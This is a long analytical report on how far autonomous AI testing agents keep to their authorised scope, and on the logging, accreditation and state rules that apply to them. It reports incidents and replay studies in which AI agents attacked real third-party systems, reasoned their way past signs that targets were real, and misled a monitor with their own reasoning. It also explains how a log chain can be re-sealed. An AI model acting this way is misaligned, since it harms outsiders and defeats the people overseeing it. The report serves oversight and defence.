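A testing agent working for a client should be safer than these agents because it usually has a written scope and, if the vendor is competent, a harness that enforces it. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that the harness and standing instructions from its products can reduce its models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If an agent started with a breach rate of 30%, a hundredfold reduction would leave three breaches in every thousand runs, which would still worry a vendor that runs thousands of tests.

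The AWS and Cathedral cases described earlier mainly concern what the permission covered, whereas ScopeBench measures whether an agent obeys a clearly set limit.

Published cases are a poor guide to how often commercial agents break their limits. A vendor has little reason to disclose a violation, and the affected third party may never find out. A buyer could learn more by asking how many out-of-scope actions the vendor's harness has blocked per engagement. A high number would show that the agent often tries to leave the scope, but a low number would be reassuring only if the vendor could also show that the harness catches such attempts.

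### Failure of the set-up or failure of judgement

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than a failure of the model. On this view, the models followed their instructions. The prompts described everything as simulated and set no limit on where to look. Cyber exercises also often contain realistic details, so such details were weak evidence that a target was real. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, took a similar view of both companies' incidents and described the OpenAI breach as more about containment than about an attacker.

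Several facts support this view. In Anthropic's cases, a closed network connection would have prevented all the harm. The early version of Opus 4.6 also tried and failed to end its task, which suggests it wasn't reckless, at least at the start of the run. In all three organisations' tests, agents faced tasks that were impossible, or that looked impossible because of someone's mistake.

In September, after studying the runs more closely, Anthropic still considered the misconfiguration the immediate cause, but it now also found two faults in the models. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to continue even when this could cause harm.

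The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model said its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it continued about as often as before, so a false belief that the target was simulated can't fully explain why it continued.

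Opus 4.7 failed differently, in that it recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise had permission to attack it. When Anthropic asked the model in replays whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not extend that far. A human tester with the same information would be expected to ask those questions before starting.

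The research model looked best in July because it had stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed that moment, letting the model take up to ten more actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent 5.5% chance of backing off in each further ten actions, half of such runs would stop within about 120 actions, but if the chances were not independent, some runs might never stop. The original run was lucky, and a client should not infer much from one occasion when an agent did the right thing.

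The AISI incident is the hardest to blame on the set-up alone. The agents had real internet access by design, so they were not misled by a misconfigured connection. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes an agent's reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, was more likely to be "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have treated the project's developers as part of the exercise. Faulty prompts explain some of the behaviour, but AISI found that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI remains unsure when the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

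Both readings therefore seem partly right. Mistakes in the set-up gave the agents access to real systems, and the agents kept attacking out of poor judgement after the signs had become fairly clear. The disagreement matters because it bears on whether better instructions would be enough.

Anthropic's replays suggest that explicit statements keep a model within its limits much better than hints do. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

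Even an explicit statement of scope quickly became less effective. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 run that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. An engagement can run to thousands of turns, so stating the scope once at the start may do little to restrain an agent that has already begun to drift. Repeating the scope in every prompt, as Noumi and colleagues advise, should therefore help, but the harness check is still needed because the model failed to stop in 10% of replays even under the best conditions.

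The same bias can mislead a supervisor. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors reviewed the Mythos 5 run afterwards and flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half. This is another reason to show human reviewers the actual command instead of the agent's account of it.

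### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic built three simulated scenarios to compare its models. The first is a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise that can only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counts the runs in which the model takes a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The second sets ordinary programming tasks that the model cannot finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its environment. The third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models compared carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs.

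| Model | Severe harm in the flag exercise | Attempts to cross the boundary in programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behave much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in the flag exercise they caused severe harm more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The improvement is therefore mostly due to how unusually bad Mythos 5 was. The programming tasks show a clearer downward trend. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order of the models, and says the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce because another model tries to provoke bad behaviour in each run.

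Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so these runs cannot show whether the models would have held back from harming a real company. The better results are also in doubt, since a model may behave well because it suspects a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

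Training clearly has some effect on whether agents keep to their limits. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks and earned its reward only by accepting that it could not finish them. The difference between the versions looked small in Anthropic's tests at the time. The company released the other version, partly because its employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake. A testing firm that replaces the model inside its agent could unknowingly introduce a similar fault, so clients should ask the firm to repeat its scope tests whenever the model changes.

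## Records, outside checks and government red teams

A client usually learns after the test whether the agent stayed within its limits, and mostly from the testing firm, which has an interest in reporting that it did. The firm's account is more credible if it comes with a log that nobody could have changed undetected, and more credible still if someone outside the firm followed the test.

### What a record should contain

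In the online shop example, the agent deleted the fake customer 90001 after the shop's manager approved it. A useful record of that step would include:

- the exact request, the account the agent used, the address it contacted and the time
- the entry in the target list and the action rule that allowed it
- the reason the model gave, and the alternatives it considered
- who approved the step, what that person saw on the screen, and what authority they had
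- the server's answer, and anything somebody still has to undo
- the versions of the model and the harness

APTS covers most of these. Its first tier includes AR-004, on logging decision points, and AR-006, on recording the reasoning and the alternatives. HO-005, which requires a record of who delegated authority to whom, appears only in the second tier. The Iowa arrests show that an approver's name is of little use without that record.

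The model's stated reason is the least reliable item on the list, as the Mythos 5 run showed. It still helps explain a breach, because an agent that mistook a real target for a simulation needs a different remedy from one that correctly identified the target as real.

A complete log also contains passwords and customers' details, which makes it worth stealing. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source logging package by Brian Kuan that keeps only hashes and redacted summaries of the values an agent uses. This protects the customers, but a reviewer may not be able to tell which customer's record the agent deleted. The firm could instead encrypt the full commands and give the client the key.

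### How linked hashes reveal changes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of text. If one character of the text changes, so does the hash. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

rᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. Suppose a log has 1,000 records, and someone at the firm edits record 412 to hide a request to the dentist's server. The hash stored with record 412 no longer matches the record's content. If the editor replaces that hash, the one stored with record 413 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone with the file can run this check without the firm's permission.

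But whoever holds the file can hide an edit by recomputing all the hashes from 412 to 1,000, which takes a computer well under a second. Help Net Security points out that an operator can also delete a whole day this way and "re-seal" the chain. A chain that only the firm holds therefore offers little protection against tampering by the firm.

The remedy is a witness, an outside party who regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness has stored 600 and h₆₀₀, the firm cannot alter or drop any of the first 600 records without being caught, but it can still rewrite later ones. If the agent takes five actions a minute and the witness stores new values every hour, the firm can change up to 300 records at any time. The client could easily be the witness, since the firm only has to send it two numbers an hour. An insurer or a regulator might prefer someone with no stake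 in the test.

Even a witness can't detect an action missing from the firm's log, but the client can look for one by comparing that log with its own servers' logs. If the shop's servers received 5,212 requests from the firm's addresses and the firm's log lists 5,190, the firm has 22 requests to explain. The dentist's server has a log too, but the dentist has no reason to compare it with anything.

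### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

In July, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal software service. An agent with that much control over the machine that stores its log could rewrite the log and re-seal the chain. It might also destroy records accidentally, for example by deleting files to free up disk space.

One way to meet AR-020, "Audit Trail Isolation from the Agent Runtime", is for the harness to send each record to a separate machine that accepts new lines but offers no way to change or delete old ones. The harness should send the record before it runs the action and add the result afterwards. Otherwise, a crash just after the action could leave it unrecorded.

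OWASP requires hash chains (AR-012) in the first tier of APTS but requires isolating the records from the agent only in the second. A first-tier platform can therefore keep its chain where the agent can reach it, which gives buyers less protection than "tamper-evident" suggests. Kuan's package also normally runs inside the agent, although it can collect records from outside gateways.

Logs can be too long for a person to read in full, so software has to search them for breaches while people check samples and anything the software flags. Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to get through the log of the attack on Hugging Face.

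### What a claim of conformance leaves unproved

OWASP's *APTS* has no certifying body and gives a vendor's self-assessment the same validity as an outside assessment, so a vendor can claim that its platform meets the standard without outside review. The standard includes a template for such claims and a guide for buyers who want to question them.

Self-assessment can reveal faults. Dos Santos tested his own harness, NeuroSploit, and reported that it scanned a target outside the signed grant. But a vendor trying to sell its product has less reason to look for such a fault or to publish it. The first tier includes the promise that a platform "will not test outside scope", but a self-assessed claim shows only that the vendor believes this.

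Even a correct claim covers only the platform, but a client also wants to know what happened in its own test. An operator may have mistyped an address or switched off a control, or the vendor may have changed the model since the assessment. APTS requires vendors to track model changes (AR-019) and retest safety controls after updates (AR-017), but both requirements are in the second tier.

Once certification opens, the Cloud Security Alliance's APAS would use an outside evaluator. The evaluator has to confirm findings without relying on the agent's own account. For the stronger claims, the evaluator also has to measure coverage against a list of systems that the agent did not compile, so that an agent can't look thorough by discovering fewer systems. But the Alliance forbids anyone to present an APAS certificate as proof that a system is safe to deploy, so a certificate would not settle whether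 the agent stays in scope.

The industry body CREST already offers outside assessment. In *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, Poireault (2026) reports that CREST added an optional AI module to its standard for testing firms in July. An independent assessor examines how the firm governs its use of AI. Dissatisfied clients can complain to CREST, which can act against an accredited firm through its existing complaints and discipline process, whereas APTS gives them nowhere to complain.

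According to Poireault's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026), CREST accredited the first ten firms by 3 September, just over five weeks after applications opened. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, had said the launch would mean less if members took months to qualify. The speed may reflect good preparation, but it is also a reason to ask how much the assessors checked. Because CREST accredits firms rather than agents, the accreditation can't show that a particular agent kept to its limits in a particular week.

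### A supervised test of a European bank

In threat-led penetration testing, a red team imitates the attackers most likely to target a particular institution, and a public authority follows the test from start to finish. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant banks to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which follow TIBER-EU, a testing framework published by the European Central Bank (ECB).

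The authority starts the process by notifying the bank. It assigns a test manager and at least one alternate, who take part in every phase. Within three months the bank sends a project plan, a code name for the test and the contact details of its control team lead, the employee who will run the test from inside the bank.

The bank then forms a control team, and the authority checks its membership. The team can include staff from a supplier whose systems are involved, but it is as small as possible because the defenders must not know that a test is under way. Outside the team, almost nobody at the bank except top management is told.

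Within six months of the notification, the bank submits a scope document that lists all its critical functions, including any it wants to leave out, with reasons. For each system in the test, the document states which supplier, if any, runs it and in which countries the bank uses the system. The bank's management body approves the document, and then the authority does. The online shop could have used a document like this to find out who ran its help desk.

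The control team chooses the testers, but the authority can block the contract if the testers are not qualified. An outside red team needs a manager with five years' experience, at least two more testers with two years each, and five references. Threat specialists from outside the bank study the threats to it and propose scenarios, and the control team lead picks at least three. The specialists may belong to the same company as the testers if the two teams are kept apart. The testers turn the chosen scenarios into a plan that sets out the attack paths they expect to take and the techniques they may and may not use. The control team and the authority must both approve it.

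The attack lasts at least twelve weeks. The testers report to the control team and the test managers at least once a week, and both the control team lead and the test managers must approve any change to the scope, targets or timetable. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login, so that they can still test the later stages.

The bank's control team lead may suspend the test in exceptional circumstances that threaten data, assets or critical services. The regulation gives the authority no matching power, but the bank needs the authority's approval to continue in a limited form with the defenders taking part. Leaving the decision to suspend with the bank seems sensible, because its staff will notice failing payments long before a supervisor does.

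Afterwards, the red team has four weeks to write its report. The defenders write their own, listing which attack steps they detected and the matching log entries. The two sides then replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end. The bank writes a summary for the authority's approval and a plan for repairs. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the test is not graded as a pass or fail.

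Finally, the authority issues an attestation, a signed statement that the test followed the rules. The template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) lists the plans, reports and summary that the authority examined. It does not list raw logs, although an authority may add other documents. The testers report their own departures from the plan, so a red team that strayed onto an outsider's server and left this out of its report could still get a clean attestation if the defenders didn't notice. The authority's close involvement makes this less likely, but a log with an outside witness would make it considerably harder.

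The regulation does not mention AI. It bans testers from including out-of-scope systems without authorisation and requires "scope and date kill switches", and both rules apply to agents as well as people. But the qualifications it requires are all for people, so a bank can't meet them with an agent alone. Weekly reports are also infrequent for software, since an agent taking five actions a minute around the clock would take about 50,000 between reports.

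Britain's equivalent is CBEST, which began in 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes a similar process in four phases, with a small control group inside the firm. The firm needs the regulator's approval to add or remove a member of the group, and must immediately report any suspected leak of the secret. Regulators can also ask for a test after an incident. They normally receive the results unredacted, whereas EU test managers can ask for reports without sensitive details. Testers need CBEST accreditation, which CREST administers.

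### Government red teams

Governments also test their own networks by attacking them. In the US Defense Department, the National Security Agency certifies each cyber red team, and US Cyber Command accredits it to work on the department's networks. The red team and the organisation under test agree on ground rules beforehand. The department can authorise these tests itself because it owns the networks.

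The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does similar work for the civilian side of the US government. It tests companies and local governments only when they ask. Since 2021, however, Congress has let it look for weaknesses in federal agencies' systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies". Even when an agency hasn't agreed to a test, the federal government both owns the systems and employs the testers.

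That power lets CISA test things that ordinary contracts exclude. In a 2023 exercise, its red team spent months inside one federal organisation and used a trusted connection to get into a second. CISA said afterwards that testers rarely examine such routes, partly because of network ownership and legal agreements, but that real attackers find them valuable.

Red teams rely on a few people inside the organisation who know about the test to prevent them from being mistaken for real attackers. Americans call these people trusted agents. When the defenders report an intrusion, a trusted agent asks the red team whether it was responsible, which practitioners call deconfliction. In European tests, the control team does this job. Its members usually work outside the defending team, so the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) tells them to arrange to be kept informed of what the defenders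 are doing. They can then step in before somebody shuts down a payment system or calls the police.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because nobody responds if a criminal breaks in during the test and the trusted agents assume it is the red team. A human tester can usually remember whether they logged in to a certain server at 3 a.m., but an operator with eight sub-agents running overnight has to look it up. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. With a complete, live log, an operator could check in seconds.

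The Defense Department issued its manual on certifying red teams in 2013 and an instruction on red teams in January 2024, before any AI agent could complete a whole network attack. An agent would presumably be treated as one of a certified team's tools. That would leave the same gap as in the EU rules, because the team has to show that it is competent but nobody has to show that the agent stays in scope.

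### How testers use AI in supervised tests

For now, the firms that run threat-led tests are more cautious than the rules require. The November CREST research, which drew on 26 providers and two industry roundtables and focused on finance, found that 81% of providers used AI beyond experiments. Pogorelec reports that the most common use was writing reports, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. Of the providers, 65% expect AI to support at least 40% of their tasks in these tests within a year.

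Eleven regulated providers answered a question about whether AI may carry out testing activities autonomously. None allowed it, but one commercial provider did. The numbers are small, and supervised firms have good reason to answer cautiously. But the firms also seem worried about the risk itself, since 68% ranked scope and operational control among their top three risks.

CREST also asked which uses of AI most clearly need the client's explicit approval. About 92% chose sending client information to an outside AI service, and 62% chose autonomous test actions. The second figure is surprisingly low given what agents did in July, although firms that never let AI act alone may not have thought much about the question.

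Waiting for human approval distorts the results of threat-led tests in a way it doesn't in ordinary ones, because threat-led tests measure how quickly the defenders notice and respond. An agent that waits two hours for a signature gives the defenders two extra hours that a real attacker would not. CREST recommends recording such delays and taking them into account when drawing conclusions.

### Who pays for damage

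If the agent damages the client's own systems, the contract between the client and the testing firm mostly decides who pays. These contracts usually cap the firm's liability, often at about the fee for the test. Suppose the shop paid $30,000 for its test, the firm's liability is capped at that amount, and the agent takes down the checkout for a weekend, costing the shop $200,000. The shop bears $170,000 of the loss even if the firm was careless, unless the contract or the law lifts the cap for serious negligence. The firm is unlikely to recover much from the company whose model it used, because AI companies limit their liability too.

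A client can improve its position by writing requirements into the contract. OWASP gives each APTS requirement a versioned reference for this purpose. If the firm promised to meet APTS-v0.1.0-SE-006, which requires a check before each action, and the log shows that the harness skipped the check, the shop can claim for breach of contract without arguing about what a careful tester would have done.

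The cap does not bind outsiders such as the dentist whose server the agent attacked on 9 March. The dentist has no contract with the shop or the firm and could sue both for negligence, the shop because it forgot to delete a DNS entry and the firm because it relied on a list of addresses that was eight days old. A court might divide the loss between them, and the log would be the main evidence of which list the harness was using. But the dentist first has to find out who was responsible, and the companies Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusions.

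The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, lets people claim for damage from a defective product without proving negligence. It will not help the dentist much, because only individuals can claim and it excludes damage to data used for professional purposes.

Whether the firm can pay depends on its insurance. The European Commission requires outside testers in DORA tests to carry full professional indemnity insurance, including for misconduct and negligence. Ordinary clients can ask for the same, but should check the exclusions. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a clause for professional liability policies that excludes claims arising from any use of AI. A testing firm with that clause in its policy would be insured for its human testers' mistakes but not for its agent's. Kuan told Help Net Security that insurers are starting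 to ask about tamper-evident logs, which suggests that some would rather set a price for the risk than refuse to cover it.

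## What states have already committed to

The limits on a government's cyber operations come from UN norms, the law of armed conflict, national policies and a few recent declarations. Only some of these apply to offensive operations, and even fewer deal with autonomy. The contracts and computer crime laws that bind a testing firm mostly do not bind a government that breaks into another country's computers.

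### The UN norms of 2015

In 2015 government experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then adopted a resolution by consensus that called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, considers the experts' negotiations the most influential on the subject.

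Several of the norms in the UN (2015) report bear directly on attacks:

- A state should not conduct or knowingly support an operation that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or impairs its service to the public, contrary to the state's obligations under international law.
- A state should not harm another state's authorised emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with cyber incidents, or use its own teams for malicious activity abroad.
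- A state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts committed through computers.

The norm on infrastructure adds very little to what international law already forbids. It also depends on intention. Suppose a state's AI agent guesses passwords at a foreign ministry and locks out the engineers of an electricity company that shares the ministry's login service. The state has impaired critical infrastructure, but its officials can say they never meant to. American and British computer crime laws also depend on intention, so they have the same problem when a testing agent goes outside its permitted scope.

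The norm on response teams is the closest to an entry on a deny list. It has no exception for otherwise lawful operations, and many national teams publish their names and contact details, so an operator could add their systems to the deny list in a harness without much trouble.

The norm on territory matters because attackers commonly work through rented or hijacked servers in other countries. In a follow-up report, UN experts (2021) explained that a state's duty to act begins when it knows about an attack or is notified in good faith. It should take reasonable steps but need not monitor everything on its networks. Under a related norm, listed in UNIDIR's online Cyber Policy Portal, states should respond to appropriate requests to stop attacks from their territory on another state's critical infrastructure. These norms suit attacks that last for weeks. If a foreign ministry took twelve hours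 to forward a request to the right office, an agent working at about five actions a minute, the pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, would take about 3,600 actions in that time.

Under another norm, in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021), states should try to prevent malicious tools and techniques from spreading. If an agent copies part of its software onto a target, others could find and take it. But the norm covers proliferation in general and does not require any particular precaution.

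All eleven norms are voluntary, and the UN experts added that they do not seek to limit or prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law. None limits autonomy, so a state could run an agent at the equivalent of APTS's L4 for a month and probably comply with all eleven if the agent only copied documents from a ministry.

### The Global Mechanism

The UN now has a permanent forum where states could add to the norms, the Global Mechanism on information and communications technologies (ICT) security. It replaces two decades of temporary groups, according to *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, by EU Cyber Direct. The forum held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled meetings of the forum's thematic groups for 7 to 11 December.

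Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* lists five subjects for the forum: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for states with less capacity. State offensive operations fall within these subjects, and the forum can discuss autonomous agents, but it has so far produced no rule on them.

A rule on agents may not come soon. The UN Global Mechanism works by consensus, and its members disagree about what kind of commitment they want. According to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the July session, Russia's delegation pressed for legally binding agreements. Western governments have generally preferred to apply existing norms and law. A narrow voluntary rule on agents might avoid this dispute, but someone would have to propose it first.

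### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict is binding and covers offensive cyber operations during a war. Its main modern text is the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The principle of distinction allows parties to a conflict to attack only military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. The rules on precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

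The 2015 experts noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction (collected in UNIDIR, 2019), but did not explain how they apply to computer networks. The most detailed attempt to do so is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The manual contains 154 rules and is not legally binding, but government lawyers often consult it.

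| Tallinn rule | What the attacker must do | Difficulty with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 113, proportionality | Refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | Someone has to estimate the harm before the agent has found its route |
| 115, verification | Do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a military objective | The agent may find the target after the last human decision |
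| 116, choice of means | Choose the feasible method that does least harm to civilians | The agent may choose the method |
| 119, cancellation | Stop if it becomes apparent that the target is protected | Someone must notice in time and have a working stop control |
| 120, warnings | Warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it | A warning may give the operation away |

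These duties are fairly similar to the testers' controls. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and testing firms have shown that checking every action against a target list is practical. A commander who relied only on an instruction in the prompt would therefore find it hard to argue that nothing more was feasible. But no court has ruled on this, and an enemy's network is much harder to list than a client's.

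The manual defines a cyber attack narrowly, as an operation that the attacker can reasonably expect to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts thought that disabling a machine counted as damage if the repair required new physical parts, but they disagreed about lesser interference. Most also thought that data was not an "object". On that view, wiping a company's customer records might not be an attack, so the rules on verifying the target would not fully apply. APTS would require a human decision for the same deletion, even at L4. Some states protect more than the manual does. France, for example, considers civilian data such as bank records protected.

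No rule in the manual sets a maximum level of autonomy. The duties fall on people, so the commander who launches an agent remains responsible for taking precautions. This works well enough when the commander has chosen the target, but it is harder to apply when the agent picks a server hundreds of steps into an operation, because the commander did not know about that server when deciding to attack. Additional Protocol I also obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. It does not specify whether replacing the model inside an agent makes the agent a new weapon, although ScopeBench shows how much the choice of model can matter.

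Most state hacking happens outside armed conflict, where these rules do not apply. The *Tallinn Manual* does not treat peacetime spying as unlawful in itself, though the methods a state uses may be. Britain does not accept that entering a foreign network by itself violates a separate rule of sovereignty, whereas France takes a much stricter view of intrusions into its own systems. The weakest legal limits therefore apply to peacetime operations to copy files, the task for which long-running agents seem best suited.

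### Britain's principles for its cyber force

Britain's National Cyber Force, created in 2020, carries out the country's offensive cyber operations. It described its approach in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). According to RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*, a collection of reactions from six experts, this was the first time Britain had set out the operating principles and thinking behind such operations.

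The UK has set three principles for its cyber operations, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Operations must be "accountable", meaning that they follow domestic and international law; "precise" in their timing and targeting; and "calibrated", meaning that someone carefully assesses their intended impact. In its press release, the UK government contrasts this approach with the "reckless and indiscriminate activities" of others.

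The document covers only state offensive operations, which is unusual among public texts. Its principles do not limit how many steps software may take between human decisions, but precision and calibration imply that officers know roughly what their tools will do. That is reasonable to expect of a program that runs fixed instructions, but less so of an agent like those that solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which had no planted way in. An officer could carefully assess the intended impact of such an agent and still be wrong about the route it would take.

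Britain has not published the tests it uses to decide whether an operation meets the principles, so outsiders can't tell whether "precise" requires something like a signed target list or only that an officer use careful judgment.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense has much more specific rules on autonomy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets after activation without further action by an operator. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

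Several of the detailed requirements would suit a hacking agent very well:

- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.
- Its controls must show trained operators what the system will do, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment.
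- A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the intended setting can require a new review.

But the directive explicitly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The original version, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), contains the same exclusion. DefenseScoop drew attention to it when the revised directive came out in 2023. The directive also covers only the Defense Department, which Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out leaves out the CIA.

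The directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often describe it as stricter than it is. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), the department maintained that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had explained before the 2023 revision that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The 2023 version kept the looser standard of appropriate judgment. A diplomat who proposed extending the directive to cyberspace would therefore be proposing a review process, with no fixed point at which an agent has to wait for a person.

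The department's five ethical principles for AI apply more widely, including to cyber operations. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. This is a kind of stop control, but the principle doesn't set a time limit, require a test, or specify who may use it.

### The revision of 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum's public text does not mention offensive cyber operations or require the Pentagon to remove the exclusion, but it provides for a classified annex that could cover such operations.

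The memorandum requires all national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct them when needed. The requirement applies to intelligence agencies as well as the military, so unlike the directive, it should cover an offensive agent run by the CIA. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Understandably, the government does not want a supplier to switch off a system in the middle of a war. But this also means the AI company can't act as an outside check on a government's agent the way Claude Code's refusal did in the ARTEMIS experiment.

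Trump also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in 2024, along with its associated guidance. That guidance had required extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI, including malware in which AI writes or rewrites code without human oversight in a way that risks unintended spread or damage to infrastructure. It was probably the closest the United States had come to a public rule on offensive AI agents.

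Congress may add its own requirements. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would require human supervision, ways to stop a system, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central register of failures and near misses. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion. These provisions concern autonomous weapons and military AI, and they would cover an offensive cyber agent only if the final definitions included it.

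The United States has separate rules on who approves a cyber operation. Under a 2012 directive that Edward Snowden leaked, the president had to approve operations likely to cause deaths, serious damage or retaliation. Trump replaced it in 2018 with a classified memorandum that made it easier to delegate such decisions to the military. Both concern approval of an operation as a whole, so a president could approve one in which an AI agent made every later decision.

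### Declarations on military AI and commercial hacking tools

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) began as an American initiative and is not legally binding. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states agree to review military AI for compliance with the law, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems within well-defined uses, and keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

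The declaration does not single out cyber operations, but its wording on military AI is broad enough to include a military hacking agent. It does not cover civilian intelligence agencies, which do much of the world's state hacking. Its standard for autonomy is appropriate care by trained personnel, so each state can decide how long its agent may work alone.

The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in 2024, deals with the trade in commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware. Its 2025 code of practice for states is voluntary, and more than 20 states backed it. They commit to principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency, both when they regulate the companies that sell these products and when they use the products themselves. The code therefore covers offensive agents that a government buys, but mostly not those it builds itself.

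The code asks states that restrict the trade in intrusion tools not to obstruct legitimate uses such as authorised penetration testing. This is sensible because legitimate and illegitimate uses often need the same software. An export ban on any agent that can move through a network would stop a hospital from hiring a foreign testing firm. The code lets governments justify their own use of these tools through law, oversight and precision, without requiring the target's permission. It sets no limit on autonomy for either testers or governments.

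### The initiatives of November 2026

Three initiatives followed within three weeks in November 2026, and all of them concern AI in general.

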